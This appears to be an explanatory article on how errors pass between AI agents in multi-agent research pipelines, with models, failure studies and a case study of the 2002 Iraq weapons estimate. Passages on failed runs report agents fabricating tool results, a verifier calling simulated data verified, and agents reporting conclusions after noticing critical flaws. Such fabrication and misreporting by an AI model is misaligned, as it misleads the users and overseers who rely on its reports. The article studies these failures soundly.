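# Error propagation in multi-agent AI research pipelines with one integrating agent

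## How a research pipeline with one integrating agent works

A multi-agent research pipeline is a group of AI agents that answers a research question by dividing it up. An AI agent is a large language model that repeatedly calls a tool, such as a web search, reads the result and chooses its next step. In the most common arrangement, one agent splits the question into parts and gives each part to another agent, called a subagent, which works separately and sends back a report. The first agent then merges the reports into a single answer. Developers call this first agent the orchestrator, the lead agent or the synthesizer. Here it is called the integrating agent, because the part of its job that matters most for errors is receiving every report and writing the final text.

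A handoff is any point where one agent's output becomes another agent's input. Error propagation occurs when a mistake, such as a misread page or a badly worded instruction, passes across handoffs and affects what the user reads. A wrong figure can reach the answer without any agent deceiving another.

### One question, from plan to citations

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described such a pipeline in detail in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025). One example in the article is a request for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms.

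The lead agent first plans its approach and saves the plan to a separate memory. A language model can work only with the text in its context window, which has a limited size measured in word fragments called tokens. The 2025 system cut off text beyond 200,000 tokens, so a plan kept only in the context window could have been lost.

Next the lead agent writes an assignment for each subagent. For the board members, it could sensibly give each subagent a batch of companies. Anthropic found that an assignment needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. Early versions of the lead agent wrote short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then looked into the 2021 shortage of car chips while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025. The prompts also specified one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls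 for a simple fact, two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each for a comparison, and more than ten subagents for complex research.

The subagents search at the same time. Each starts with short, broad queries, evaluates the results, narrows its search and returns condensed findings. In the 2025 version, the lead agent waited for every subagent in a batch to finish and could not redirect one mid-search. The subagents also could not consult one another, and one slow search could delay the whole process.

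Once the reports arrive, the lead agent combines them and decides whether they are enough. If some companies are missing, it can send out more subagents or change its strategy. When it has enough, the findings go to a separate CitationAgent, which reads the documents and the research report to find where each citation belongs. The user then receives the report with its citations.

### Reasons for dividing the work, and the price

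Anthropic describes search as compression, in which a researcher reduces a vast body of text to the little that matters. Each subagent does this in its own context window, so the raw pages never fill the lead agent's window. Separate windows also keep one line of search from influencing the others. LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, reports related experiments in *Open Deep Research* (2025). A single agent gave worse answers when a request had several sub-topics, because the search results for all of them accumulated in one window. LangChain also warned that agents writing sections of a report in parallel can perform poorly. It therefore used parallel agents only for the research and had the report written in one go, so all the integration happens in a single step.

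On an internal Anthropic research test, a system with Claude Opus 4 as lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. On a question about board members, the multi-agent system found the correct answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed. However, Anthropic's agents typically used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many as a chat.

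Anthropic writes that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help to spend enough tokens. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. The 90.2% gain therefore does not isolate the benefit of dividing the work, and a good part of it may come from using more tokens. In a more direct comparison, Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* reports that multi-agent systems use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks, partly because agents have to summarize their results for each handoff.

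### Research agents in late 2026

The layout is still in use and has spread. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe an update to GPT-6 Pro in which multiple agents work on different parts of a task in parallel, and users can open completed tasks to see what each agent did. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Begins Rolling Out Parallel Agents to Eligible ChatGPT Pro Users* (2026) dates the start of the rollout to October 16. Onyx, a vendor with a competing product, described OpenAI's Deep Research as a model trained to make one long series of tool calls. If that description was right, the update marks a shift for the company. The Chinese developer DeepSeek published a similar two-layer design on October 31. According to Global Times' *DeepSeek unveils ‘Super-agent’ design to handle multiple tasks in parallel* (2026), a Router assigns tasks and maintains the shared context while Workers carry them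 out independently and report back. The design is asynchronous, which addresses the waiting that Anthropic complained of in 2025.

Developers have also begun to train agents to coordinate instead of only prompting them to, as Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted. The clearest public case in Chenchen Zhang's survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) is Agent Swarm, from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot. Moonshot used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes, to train Kimi K2.5 to direct up to 100 subagents over as many as 1,500 steps. The next version, K2.6, raised the limits to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps. The survey divides the orchestrator's work into five decisions: when to create subagents, whom to delegate to, how to communicate, how to combine the results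 and when to stop. As of May 2026, it had found no explicit method for training the decision to stop, so judging when the evidence is sufficient was the least developed of the five.

Some systems also divide the writing among agents. *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (Liu, 2026) describes a system in which several planning agents agree on a research plan, then research agents investigate and draft their own sections in parallel. The system then reviews the assembled report and makes local revisions based on that review. It therefore integrates the work by editing finished sections, whereas LangChain's system has one agent write the whole report from the findings.

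Limited context has become a weaker reason to split work among agents. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes an experimental feature in the coding tool Codex that keeps notes across context windows and leaves earlier windows searchable. Astra scored 96.3% on a test of retrieving details from texts of 512,000 to a million tokens, against 73.8% for its predecessor. Single agents have also become better at checking their own work. Lingming Zhang (2026) found in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* that parallel subagents raised the share of hidden tests passed by only about 1 to 5 percentage points, at up to 3.8 times the cost of one agent. The gain was larger on hard tasks, but with one model, adding a sentence that told the single agent to examine a reference program first recovered most of it.

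The parts of a coding task depend on one another more than the parts of a research task do, so coding is a poor guide to research. Still, Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) now advises companies to merge many of their subagents back into one agent. KIberblick's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026), a German summary of that advice, lists loss of detail at each handoff among the reasons and mentions one customer whose single agent ran about twice as fast as the multi-agent version. Anthropic still uses its own multi-agent research system and recommends subagents where an overfull context measurably harms performance or where parallel tasks need fresh context windows. Broad research questions often meet both conditions.

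### What the integrating agent receives

When it writes the answer, the integrating agent has the user's question, its own plan, the assignments it wrote and the subagents' reports. Three kinds of material normally stay behind in the subagents' context windows:

- The pages they read. A report may name a director without recording whether the name came from a regulatory filing or from an old business directory.
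- The searches that failed. "No other directors found" can follow from one query or from twenty.
- The alternatives they rejected. If two lists of directors disagreed and the subagent chose one, the report may contain only the winner.

Subagents' reports are meant to leave some things out, though how much varies with the instructions and the model. Onyx presents it as an advantage that its orchestrator can follow progress without attending to how the research gets done. Omission becomes a drawback when one subagent's finding is relevant to another's task. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) calls the orchestrator an "information bottleneck" because it has to receive such a finding, recognize that it matters, and pass it on. For research in which agents build on each other's discoveries, Anthropic suggests a shared store that all of them read and write directly, but it still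 recommends starting with an orchestrator for most uses.

The citation pass returns to the source documents only after the report has been written, to attach sources to the claims it already contains. If a subagent read a page that contradicts the conclusion but left it out, the citation pass won't add it, because the report contains no claim for that page to support.

### The likeness to an all-source analyst

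An integrating agent does the same job as an all-source analyst, a role that intelligence services have long had. The analyst combines reports from every kind of source, such as intercepted messages, satellite images and informants, into one assessment. Other officers usually meet the informants and send the analyst a written account. The analyst has to decide how far to trust it and what to tell a reader who will see none of the underlying material. In a research pipeline, subagents take the place of those officers. The mistakes of intelligence analysis, and the remedies people have tried, are therefore worth studying here.

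Unlike human collectors, who differ in training, temperament and employer, subagents may be copies of one model. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that when 30 copies of a model came online together to build a game, 18 chose exactly the same name for their branch of the code. Copies in similar circumstances act alike, so if one makes a bad decision, many probably will. Anthropic expects more variety among agents that start from different contexts, as subagents with different assignments do, so this example is closer to a worst case than a forecast. Even so, a page that misleads one copy may well mislead others.

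Subagents also have "no reputation to lose", in Anthropic's words. An officer whose reports keep turning out false loses credit with the analysts who read them. Most subagents end when they return their results, so they build up no record, and the integrating agent cannot go back to ask how sure they were. But they also have no promotion to seek or past forecast to defend.

In one of the same team's experiments, a model had a role much like the analyst's. A listener agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it knew only through reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. As that rate increased, routing accuracy held near 85% for the model Mythos 5 but fell to 62% for Anthropic's Sonnet models. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a false one would eventually contradict a true one, and honest errors can be detected the same way.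 Dividing the work so that only one subagent looks up a given company removes this check, because there is no second report to contradict the first.

### Fault, error and failure

Engineers of dependable computer systems distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A fault is the cause of an error, an error is a wrong state inside the system, and a failure occurs when the system delivers a wrong result. These definitions go back to a 2004 taxonomy by Algirdas Avizienis and colleagues. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on this taxonomy, among other engineering sources.

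Suppose a company's website still names a director who resigned last month. The outdated page is a fault. When a subagent copies the name into its report, the pipeline contains an error. If the name appears in the final list, the pipeline has failed. If the integrating agent notices that a newer filing omits the director and drops the name, the fault and the error don't lead to a failure. These labels depend on where one draws the boundary of the system. The wrong report is a failure of the subagent, but for the integrating agent it is a fault in the input. Errors propagate when, from one handoff to the next, one agent's failure becomes a fault in the next agent's input.

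Rabanser and colleagues measure how well an agent withstands one class of faults by running the same tasks twice, first normally and then with injected faults such as tool timeouts. They divide the accuracy on the second run by the accuracy on the first, so an agent that falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.75. The measure covers broken tools, so an agent could score well while accepting outdated information from every page it reads.

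Some tasks come with a test that stops errors before they cause failures. For a proof in a formal language, a checker program accepts the proof only if every step follows, regardless of what the agents believed. A team of AI agents produced Google DeepMind's December 2026 number theory result, and a computer checked its main theorems this way. The checker does not test whether the formal statement captures the intended question, but it removes most of the problem. A list of directors or an assessment of a country's weapons programme has no such checker, so its reader depends far more on how sure the authors say they are.

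### Probability, odds and calibration

A probability expresses that sureness on a scale from 0 to 1. A subagent that gives 0.8 to the claim that someone sits on a board allows a 0.2 chance that the claim is false. Odds express the same judgment as a ratio, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false: 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4 to 1. Their advantage is that new evidence enters by multiplication, a form of Bayes' rule:

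new odds = old odds × (chance of this report if the claim is true ÷ chance of this report if it is false)

If a subagent would report a claim 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false, its report multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 4. A claim that started at even odds then has odds of 4 to 1, so its probability rises from 0.5 to 0.8. A second report of the same quality multiplies the odds by 4 again only if its mistakes do not depend on the first report's.

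Calibration is how closely an agent's stated probabilities match how often its claims turn out true. If an agent marks 50 claims at 80%, about 40 should be true. If only 30 are, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Rabanser and colleagues apply the idea to whole tasks. They group the answers by stated confidence, average the gaps between confidence and success rate, weighted by group size, and subtract the result from 1. The overconfident agent would score 0.8.

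A subagent can be well calibrated without helping the integrating agent decide which claims to recheck. If 80% of its claims are true and it marks every one at 80%, its calibration is perfect, but its true and false claims look the same. The subagent also needs discrimination, the tendency to give true claims higher confidence than false ones. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0, so lower is better. Fifty claims marked at 80% score 0.16 if 40 are true and 0.28 if 30 are. A subagent that marked the true claims at 95% and the false ones at 30% would score much better in either case, and the integrating agent could see which claims to search on next.

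## How errors enter and reach the final report

The integrating agent can inherit a wrong statement from a subagent or introduce one itself while merging correct reports. Error propagation covers only the inherited mistakes. The outdated director's name in the previous section is an example, because a subagent copied it into its report. If the subagent had listed the right people and the integrating agent had put one of them under the wrong company, the error would have originated with the integrating agent.

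Readers of the final report can't tell whether an error was inherited from a subagent or introduced by the integrating agent. A developer can find out by correcting the subagent's report and rerunning the merge several times, since the output varies. An inherited error disappears, while one introduced in the merge tends to come back. The source of the error affects what is worth fixing, because better searching won't help if the integrating agent mixes up companies.

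An error can also start before any subagent begins work. If the lead agent asks for a company's executives when the user wanted its board, the subagent can follow the assignment exactly and still return the wrong names as its finding.

### A model with three numbers

Suppose a question has n subtasks, each subagent returns an error with probability p, and the integrating agent catches and corrects each error with probability d. A given subtask then leaves an error in the report with probability p(1 − d). The report is free of inherited errors only if all n subtasks leave none, so:

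chance of at least one inherited error = 1 − (1 − p(1 − d))^n

With ten subtasks and p = 0.05, the chance is 40% if the integrating agent catches no errors and 22% if it catches half of them. The table keeps p at 0.05 and varies the number of subtasks and the share of errors caught.

| Subtasks | Catches none | Catches half | Catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 12% | 2% |
| 10 | 40% | 22% | 5% |
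| 30 | 79% | 53% | 14% |
| 100 | 99% | 92% | 39% |

A system with a hundred subagents, the number Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 to direct, therefore needs much better subagents or much better checking than a system with five. Under the formula, halving the subagents' error rate helps exactly as much as catching half of their errors.

The integrating agent can also introduce errors. If it does so with probability q, the chance of at least one error in the final report becomes 1 − (1 − q)(1 − p(1 − d))^n. With q = 0.1, the 22% in the example rises to 30%.

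The model rests on several assumptions that real pipelines break:

- Errors in different subtasks are independent. Copies of one model tend to share mistakes. In the extreme case, the chance of an error among ten unchecked subtasks falls from 40% to 5%, but all ten reports are then wrong at once.
- All errors are equally easy to catch. In practice, a garbled name stands out, while an outdated name from a company's own website does not.
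- Checking has no cost. A real integrating agent may also reject true findings.
- All errors matter equally. One wrong name in a list of hundreds is a blemish, but one wrong premise can overturn an argument.

### Where faults entered in 95 failed runs

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced errors through 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Most runs came from two systems. In Magentic-One (29 runs), an orchestrator directs a web surfer, a file surfer, a coder and a terminal agent. In CaptainAgent (59 runs), a manager assembles a group of experts for each question. For each run, an annotator looked for the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure, then traced its effects forward.

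In these 88 runs, the median fault entered 18% of the way through, and the median distance from fault to visible failure was two-thirds of the run. In 37 of them, the fault came before the step that human labelers had marked as decisive, usually because the plan or a list of facts already contained the wrong assumption. Across all 95 runs, 42% of the faults were bad decisions made with adequate information, 26% were fabrications, such as reporting the result of a lookup that the agent never performed, and 11% were observations that an agent misread or dropped. Misread observations typically surfaced after 8.5 steps, compared with 5 for fabrications.

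In 68 runs (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. Usually an agent had the evidence in its input but never mentioned it, though in 19 runs an agent acknowledged the evidence and continued anyway. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the agents made a new plan that changed the next action but still relied on the same false assumption.

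The sample contains only failed runs, so it leaves out every run in which an agent used the evidence and prevented a failure. The 88% therefore can't be read as the rate at which checking fails, which would put d at about 0.12. The finding that no response removed the error is almost true by definition, because the annotator recorded faults whose consequences reached the failure. The 72% is more informative because it suggests that agents could have prevented most of these failures without searching any further.

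Even that figure needs some caution. One instance of Anthropic's Claude annotated each run, and Wang, Wen and colleagues reported no check of its agreement with human annotators. Its choice of fault fell within one step of the human label in 59% of the 88 runs. An annotator that sees the whole run may also spot contradictions more easily than an agent halfway through it. The recorded runs come from older systems, and neither main system runs subagents in parallel and then merges their reports. In more than half of the Magentic-One runs, no agent produced the final answer, because the model provider's content filter had stopped the orchestrator and the surrounding software printed a fallback answer.

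The annotator also judged which safeguards could have addressed each error, though nobody reran the systems with these safeguards in place. An independent judge reading the unused evidence could have addressed the error in 74% of the runs. Restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in only 35 runs, mostly because the fault was in the plan, the assignment or a stopping rule, and a restart would have repeated it.

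Newer models show a similar gap between noticing a problem and correcting it. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 800 runs, not selected for failure, on 100 scientific research tasks, with models including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In 82.5% of the runs, the agent identified a critical flaw while reviewing its own work and then reported its conclusion without revising it. An AI judge applied the labels and agreed well with human experts overall, but the researchers have less confidence in the group of labels that includes this one. Each agent was also reviewing its own work, and an integrating agent may treat other agents' reports differently.

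In the model above, d is therefore the chance of noticing an error times the chance of correcting it once noticed. An integrating agent that notices half of the errors and corrects a fifth of those has a d of 0.1. With ten subtasks, its chance of passing on an error is 37%, barely below the 40% with no checking.

### Measuring how each agent responds to an error

Planting errors deliberately avoids the problem of looking only at failures, because the experimenter knows where each error started and also sees the runs that succeed despite it. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called REPA that uses this approach. REPA runs the same question twice under the same conditions, once unchanged and once with an injected error. Another language model, the observer, compares the two runs and scores from 0 to 1 how much each agent's input and output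 changed, with separate scores for factual errors, invented content, unfaithfulness to sources and irrelevance to the task.

REPA then estimates two quantities for each agent:

change in the agent's input = A × changes arriving from the source and from other agents

change in the agent's output = M × change in its input

A describes how incoming changes combine in the text the agent receives, and M describes how the agent responds to them. Both are matrices because one type of error can turn into another, as when a false fact leads an agent to write an irrelevant passage. A and M are fitted on paired runs and then held fixed. The effect of a new error is predicted by measuring the change where it enters, calculating the first agent's output, using that as input for the next agent, and continuing to the final answer. If an error can reach the answer by several paths, their effects are added.

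Suppose that, for one type of error, a subagent's output reflects 0.8 of a change in its source, the integrating agent's input reflects half of the change in that output, and the final answer reflects 0.6 of the change in that input. The final answer then reflects 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24 of the change in the source. If the same misleading page reaches two such subagents, the predicted change doubles to 0.48.

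Tests of REPA used three Qwen models and six ways of organizing the agents, including a chain, a vote and a hierarchy. REPA's predicted ranking of the setups, from least to most affected by an error, had an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement. Direct regression, which predicts the final change from the initial one and ignores the agents in between, reached 0.47. REPA was only slightly better at predicting the size of the change, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for direct regression. It is therefore more useful for finding the vulnerable setups than for predicting how much an error will affect them. Its scores measure how much the content changes, not the probability of a wrong answer.

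In the experiments, an error placed in material shared by all the agents lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model, while an error given to one agent lowered it by only about 2 to 4. The largest model was the most accurate without injected errors, but it still lost 21 to 33 points when the agents shared one. The small loss from a local error is encouraging, but the agents were all working on the same question, so the others could still supply the correct fact. The result may not apply to subagents with separate subtasks, which cannot correct one another in this way.

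REPA can also help separate an agent's new errors from inherited ones. It takes the decline in the agent's work and subtracts the part explained by the decline in upstream agents' work. Yu, Lu and colleagues disabled one agent in a test they call exploratory. This method identified the disabled agent 77% of the time, compared with 43% for choosing the agent whose output had changed most.

They then used REPA to choose one agent in each workflow to receive retrieved evidence. This raised accuracy by an average of 19 points over no retrieval and used 16% more tokens. Much of that gain may come from having evidence at all, so giving evidence to every agent is a better baseline for testing the targeting. The targeted version used 55 to 60% as many tokens as that baseline. Its accuracy was 4 points higher with one model, 2 points lower with another and lower by a larger margin with the third.

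### What the amplification factors measure

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) covers 260 combinations of model, benchmark and architecture with matched computing budgets. It reports that independent agents, whose outputs the system joins without comparing them, amplify errors 17.2 times. Centralized systems, which have the same layout as the pipelines described here, amplify them 4.4 times.

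The revised version of the paper, which covers six benchmarks, keeps both figures and calls them "trace-level" factors. They measure the extra computation that coordination failures cause, estimated from the tokens in the agents' logs. The factor of 17.2 cannot mean 17 times as many wrong answers, because the single agents already failed 53% of the tasks. For wrong answers, the paper defines a separate task-level factor, the failure rate of the multi-agent system divided by that of a single agent, and puts it at about 1.1 to 1.3. The overall success rates were 37.0% for independent agents, 46.3% for centralized systems and 46.6% for single agents. Dividing the corresponding failure rates gives 1.18 for independent agents and 1.01 for centralized systems.

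Even as measures of extra work, the factors are hard to interpret. The paper reports a coordination failure rate of 0% for independent agents, which have nothing to coordinate, yet gives them the highest factor for work caused by such failures. The factor by itself also did not significantly predict performance in an analysis that accounted for other features of the systems. It should not be used in place of p or d in any calculation about a research report.

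Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models from the same developer on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of finding information across web pages. With models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, strong subagents under a weak orchestrator did better than weak subagents under a strong one. With Anthropic's models, strong subagents under a weak orchestrator also beat a team of only strong models, 0.42 to 0.32.

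This result does not make a weak orchestrator a good choice. The OpenAI and Google teams did worse when mixed. In a set of 13 mixed teams, the centralized ones scored an average of 12.6 points below their all-strong counterparts. The test also favors good searchers, because an orchestrator cannot merge facts that no searcher found. A strong orchestrator might help more on questions that depend on resolving conflicting reports.

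### The stage at which research agents go wrong

Several teams have classified the failures of deep research agents, which search the web over many steps and write up the results. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, drew their categories from about 1,000 reports. They assigned 28% of failures to reasoning (such as misunderstanding the request), 33% to retrieval and 39% to writing the report. The most common single failures were inventing professional-sounding content (19%) and gathering too little information (16%).

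The most common errors differ between systems. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared two systems on 100 tasks each. Open Deep Research, running on GPT-5, drifted from the user's goal in 51 tasks and added unsupported claims in 25. Step Deep Research, running on Step-3.5-Flash, drifted in 7 and added unsupported claims in 80. They overlooked conflicts between sources, or relied too heavily on one source, in 10 and 23 tasks respectively. Because the systems used different models, these differences could come from the design, the model or both. GPT-5 also judged the runs, including its own.

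In the most detailed audit, *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 2,790 runs from two agent frameworks and three models and examined each run step by step. Two language models flagged possible errors, and human experts checked them. Errors appeared in 2.9% of retrieval steps, compared with 60.5% of steps in which the agent chose between candidate answers and 51.8% of steps in which it wrote the final answer. At least one error occurred in 97.3% of the failed runs and 36.9% of the successful ones, so agents often recover from a mistake or reach the right answer despite it.

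The audit counts a step as an error if it relies on, amplifies or finalizes an earlier mistake, but it doesn't count a failed search. One early mistake can therefore count again at every step that uses it, which may make searching look safer, and writing the answer more dangerous, than they are.

In one run, the agent had to find a snooker match that met a long list of conditions and add up the points. It settled on the 2021 UK Championship final between Zhao Xintong and Luca Brecel before checking all of them. One condition concerned the year in which the losing player had turned professional, and the agent satisfied it with Zhao's year, although Zhao had won. It then looked into the referee instead of reconsidering the match, and its final answer followed from the same wrong choice. The experts marked four of the eight steps as errors, including the last, which mainly carried the earlier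 mistake into the answer. (Anchoring on an early candidate has a section of its own below.)

The 51.8% therefore includes both inherited and new errors, and it is compatible with faults entering early, as they did in the 95 failed runs. When Wang, Feng and colleagues looked only at the first error in each failed run, they found that first errors were especially common near the beginning and end. Some failures therefore start with an early commitment, and others only when the agent writes its answer.

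### Does the integrating agent contain errors or concentrate them?

The integrating agent sees every report, so it is well placed to notice when one contradicts another. But in the basic layout no later agent reviews its conclusions, so any error it makes or misses can reach the final report. The evidence shows both effects.

Kim and colleagues provide the main evidence that checking limits the spread of errors. Systems in which an orchestrator or other agents checked the work made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than single agents, while independent agents made 4.6% more. The reduction reached 31.4% in financial analysis, where agents can readily compare figures. Centralized systems also left out previously established information at a rate of 8.3%, compared with roughly 16 to 25% for single agents. Even so, centralized systems completed no more tasks overall than single agents did.

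Later agents can also remove errors when they work in sequence. In *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026), agents answered a prompt one after another, each seeing the earlier answers. In chains of three, a score for unsupported or false content fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last, but factual accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769. The agents seem to have removed some correct material along with the errors, an effect of checking that the simple model leaves out. A chain has no parallel reports to compare, so this is only indirect evidence about merging.

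The evidence for concentration comes mainly from errors that start at the center. In 20% of the CaptainAgent runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues examined, the failure began when the manager gave its group a garbled or substituted task. The expert agents never received the real question, so even competent work could not fix the failure. The injection experiments by Yu, Lu and colleagues also support concentration, since an error in shared material did several times as much damage as one given to a single agent. When all the subagents repeat such an error, their agreement can look like confirmation.

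These results are consistent with each other if the outcome depends on where an error starts. When one subagent makes a mistake, the other reports may contradict it, and the integrating agent can use them to keep the mistake out of the final report. A mistake in the plan or in a shared source can affect every report, leaving little to contradict it, and no later step checks for mistakes made during the merge. Overlapping assignments should therefore help with a single subagent's mistake but not with a bad plan.

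None of these studies measured d for parallel subagents reporting to a current integrating agent. Measuring it would require planting known errors in individual reports, with and without overlap between the assignments, and counting how many reach the final text. The same experiment should count the true findings that the integrating agent discards, because an agent that rejects every surprising claim would score well if only errors were counted.

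## The 2002 Iraq weapons estimate and the rules that followed

The record of how errors survive a merge is much fuller for intelligence services than for AI developers. The best-documented case is the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq, a joint assessment by the US intelligence agencies. It concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. After the invasion of March 2003, investigators found neither stockpiles of these weapons nor revived programs.

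The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) and the WMD Commission's *Case Study: Iraq* (2005) traced individual claims from the first informant to the final text of the estimate. Neither official inquiry found that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments. Some informants lied, but the analysts who passed on their stories believed them, so the case is mostly one of honest error.

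### A premise that hardened

The analysts began with the reasonable hypothesis that Iraq would resume its weapons work after UN inspections ended in 1998. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, and after the 1991 Gulf War its nuclear program turned out to have been far larger than any intelligence service had estimated. Iraq then misled UN inspectors for years.

The WMD Commission faulted the analysts for coming to require proof that Iraq had no weapons and for explaining away contrary evidence, but not for the hypothesis itself. The analysts read Iraqi denials as cover stories. One CIA memorandum treated "years of fruitless searches" by UN inspectors as a sign that Iraq had hidden its mobile laboratories well. By the odds formula given earlier, a failed search should lower the odds that the target exists, because failure is more likely when there is nothing to find. The reduction is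 small if the target is well hidden, but a failed search alone can't raise the odds.

The presumption also shaped what collectors looked for. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that their instructions covered the extent of Iraq's production and the location of its hidden stocks, but not whether the weapons existed. Informants who denied that the weapons existed seemed to be lying or ignorant. A lead agent makes the same mistake if it sends subagents to find evidence for a conclusion it has already reached.

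The agencies had procedures for challenging assumptions, such as having a team argue the opposite case, but the committee found no sign that anyone had used them. Staff produced the estimate in under three weeks, between September 12 and October 1, largely from existing papers, and skipped the usual expert review. One senior official told the committee that outside experts would only have formed "an amen chorus".

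### One informant, about a hundred reports

The estimate's most alarming biological claim was that Iraq made germ agents in mobile factories. Nearly all the evidence came from an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and refused to let the Americans do so. It passed its notes to the human intelligence branch of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which sent analysts almost 100 reports between January 2000 and September 2001.

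The defense officers saw themselves as a "conduit" and left the analysts to decide whether Curveball was credible. The analysts could check only whether his account was consistent and technically possible, and it mostly was. Nobody on the American side established whether he had been in a position to see what he described. After the war, investigators learned that he had lost the relevant job in 1995 and had been outside Iraq in 1998, the year he claimed to have witnessed a fatal accident at a production site.

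As Curveball's reports circulated, the agencies' wording grew firmer. In December 2000 they wrote that "credible reporting from a single source suggests" that Iraq had produced biological agents, but added that they could not confirm it. By October 2001 CIA analysts judged that Iraq "continues to produce" at least three agents. In September 2002 CIA director George Tenet told senators that "we know" Iraq had developed mobile production. The estimate then stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. These later statements still relied mainly on Curveball.

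Three other informants seemed to confirm the story, with one report each. One retracted his report in October 2003. Another came from an Iraqi exile group, and the Defense Intelligence Agency had issued a notice in May 2002 that he was a fabricator. But the agency did not withdraw his report or attach the notice to it, so analysts had to remember the warning and recognize the report as his. By July they were using the report again, and it reached both the estimate and Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations.

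The estimate attributed the claim to "multiple sensitive sources", which was accurate but misleading. It also called Curveball "credible". The analysts apparently meant that his account was technically plausible, but an ordinary reader would think they meant he was reliable.

Repetition added to the effect. The president received short intelligence articles every morning, and the WMD Commission warned that a "daily drumbeat" of reports on one topic looks like confirmation even when they all come from the same source. A team of former senior intelligence officers found a related problem. According to Kerr, Wolfe and colleagues (2005), in *Collection and Analysis on Iraq*, the agencies' secret reporting too often described the same source in different ways, so analysts believed they had more sources than they did. Subagents can create the same illusion when one cites a press release and another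 cites a news story based on it. (How much false certainty this adds is a matter for the section on overconfident fusion.)

In 2001, two foreign services also noted that satellite images showed a wall across the path that Curveball's trucks supposedly used. Analysts set this evidence aside because it did not fit the rest of his account, and speculated that the Iraqis had put up a temporary wall to deceive satellites. When CIA officers finally questioned Curveball in March 2004, he could not explain the wall.

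### Doubts that weakened on the way up

Several people had doubted Curveball before the war. In May 2000 a Defense Department officer on loan to the CIA met him and noticed that he seemed hungover and spoke excellent English, although the foreign intelligence service had said he spoke none. In April 2002 a second foreign service wrote that some of his behavior was typical of fabricators, though it was still inclined to believe much of what he reported. The evidence was still mixed, and a careful analyst could have kept using the reports with a warning.

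Around the time of the estimate, a representative of the service that handled Curveball told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball might be a fabricator. The division chief recalled passing this on to three offices. But he thought it was "no big deal", because he assumed that the agencies had other evidence for the mobile factories. He said he learned only shortly before Powell's speech of February 5, 2003, that Curveball was the main support for the biological case.

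On December 19, 2002, one of his subordinates argued at a CIA meeting that the agency should not rely on Curveball. The analyst who covered Iraq's biological weapons replied that Curveball's reports were detailed, technically accurate and corroborated. The executive assistant who had called the meeting considered this analyst the "master" of the case. In his summary the next day, the executive assistant listed five reasons to believe Curveball and played down the objections.

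The division chief said he then warned the CIA's deputy director in person and mentioned the problem to Tenet by telephone the night before the speech. The deputy director and Tenet both denied this. The WMD Commission concluded that the criticism grew milder as people put it in writing and passed it upward. It found no evidence that CIA leaders told Powell about the criticism, though he had spent days trying to remove doubtful material from the speech. The CIA did not withdraw Curveball's reports until May 2004.

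People shared their doubts about the reports in conversations and e-mails, so anyone who read only the reports would not have seen them. The people who knew how weak the source was also did not know how much depended on him. Similarly, a subagent may have good reason to distrust a page without knowing that the integrating agent will base its conclusion on that page.

### Layering

The Senate Intelligence Committee used the word "layering" for building an assessment mainly on earlier judgments, with little new evidence. It considered this legitimate, since analysts often have to connect scattered facts. Layering becomes an error when analysts do not carry the uncertainty of the earlier judgments into the new assessment.

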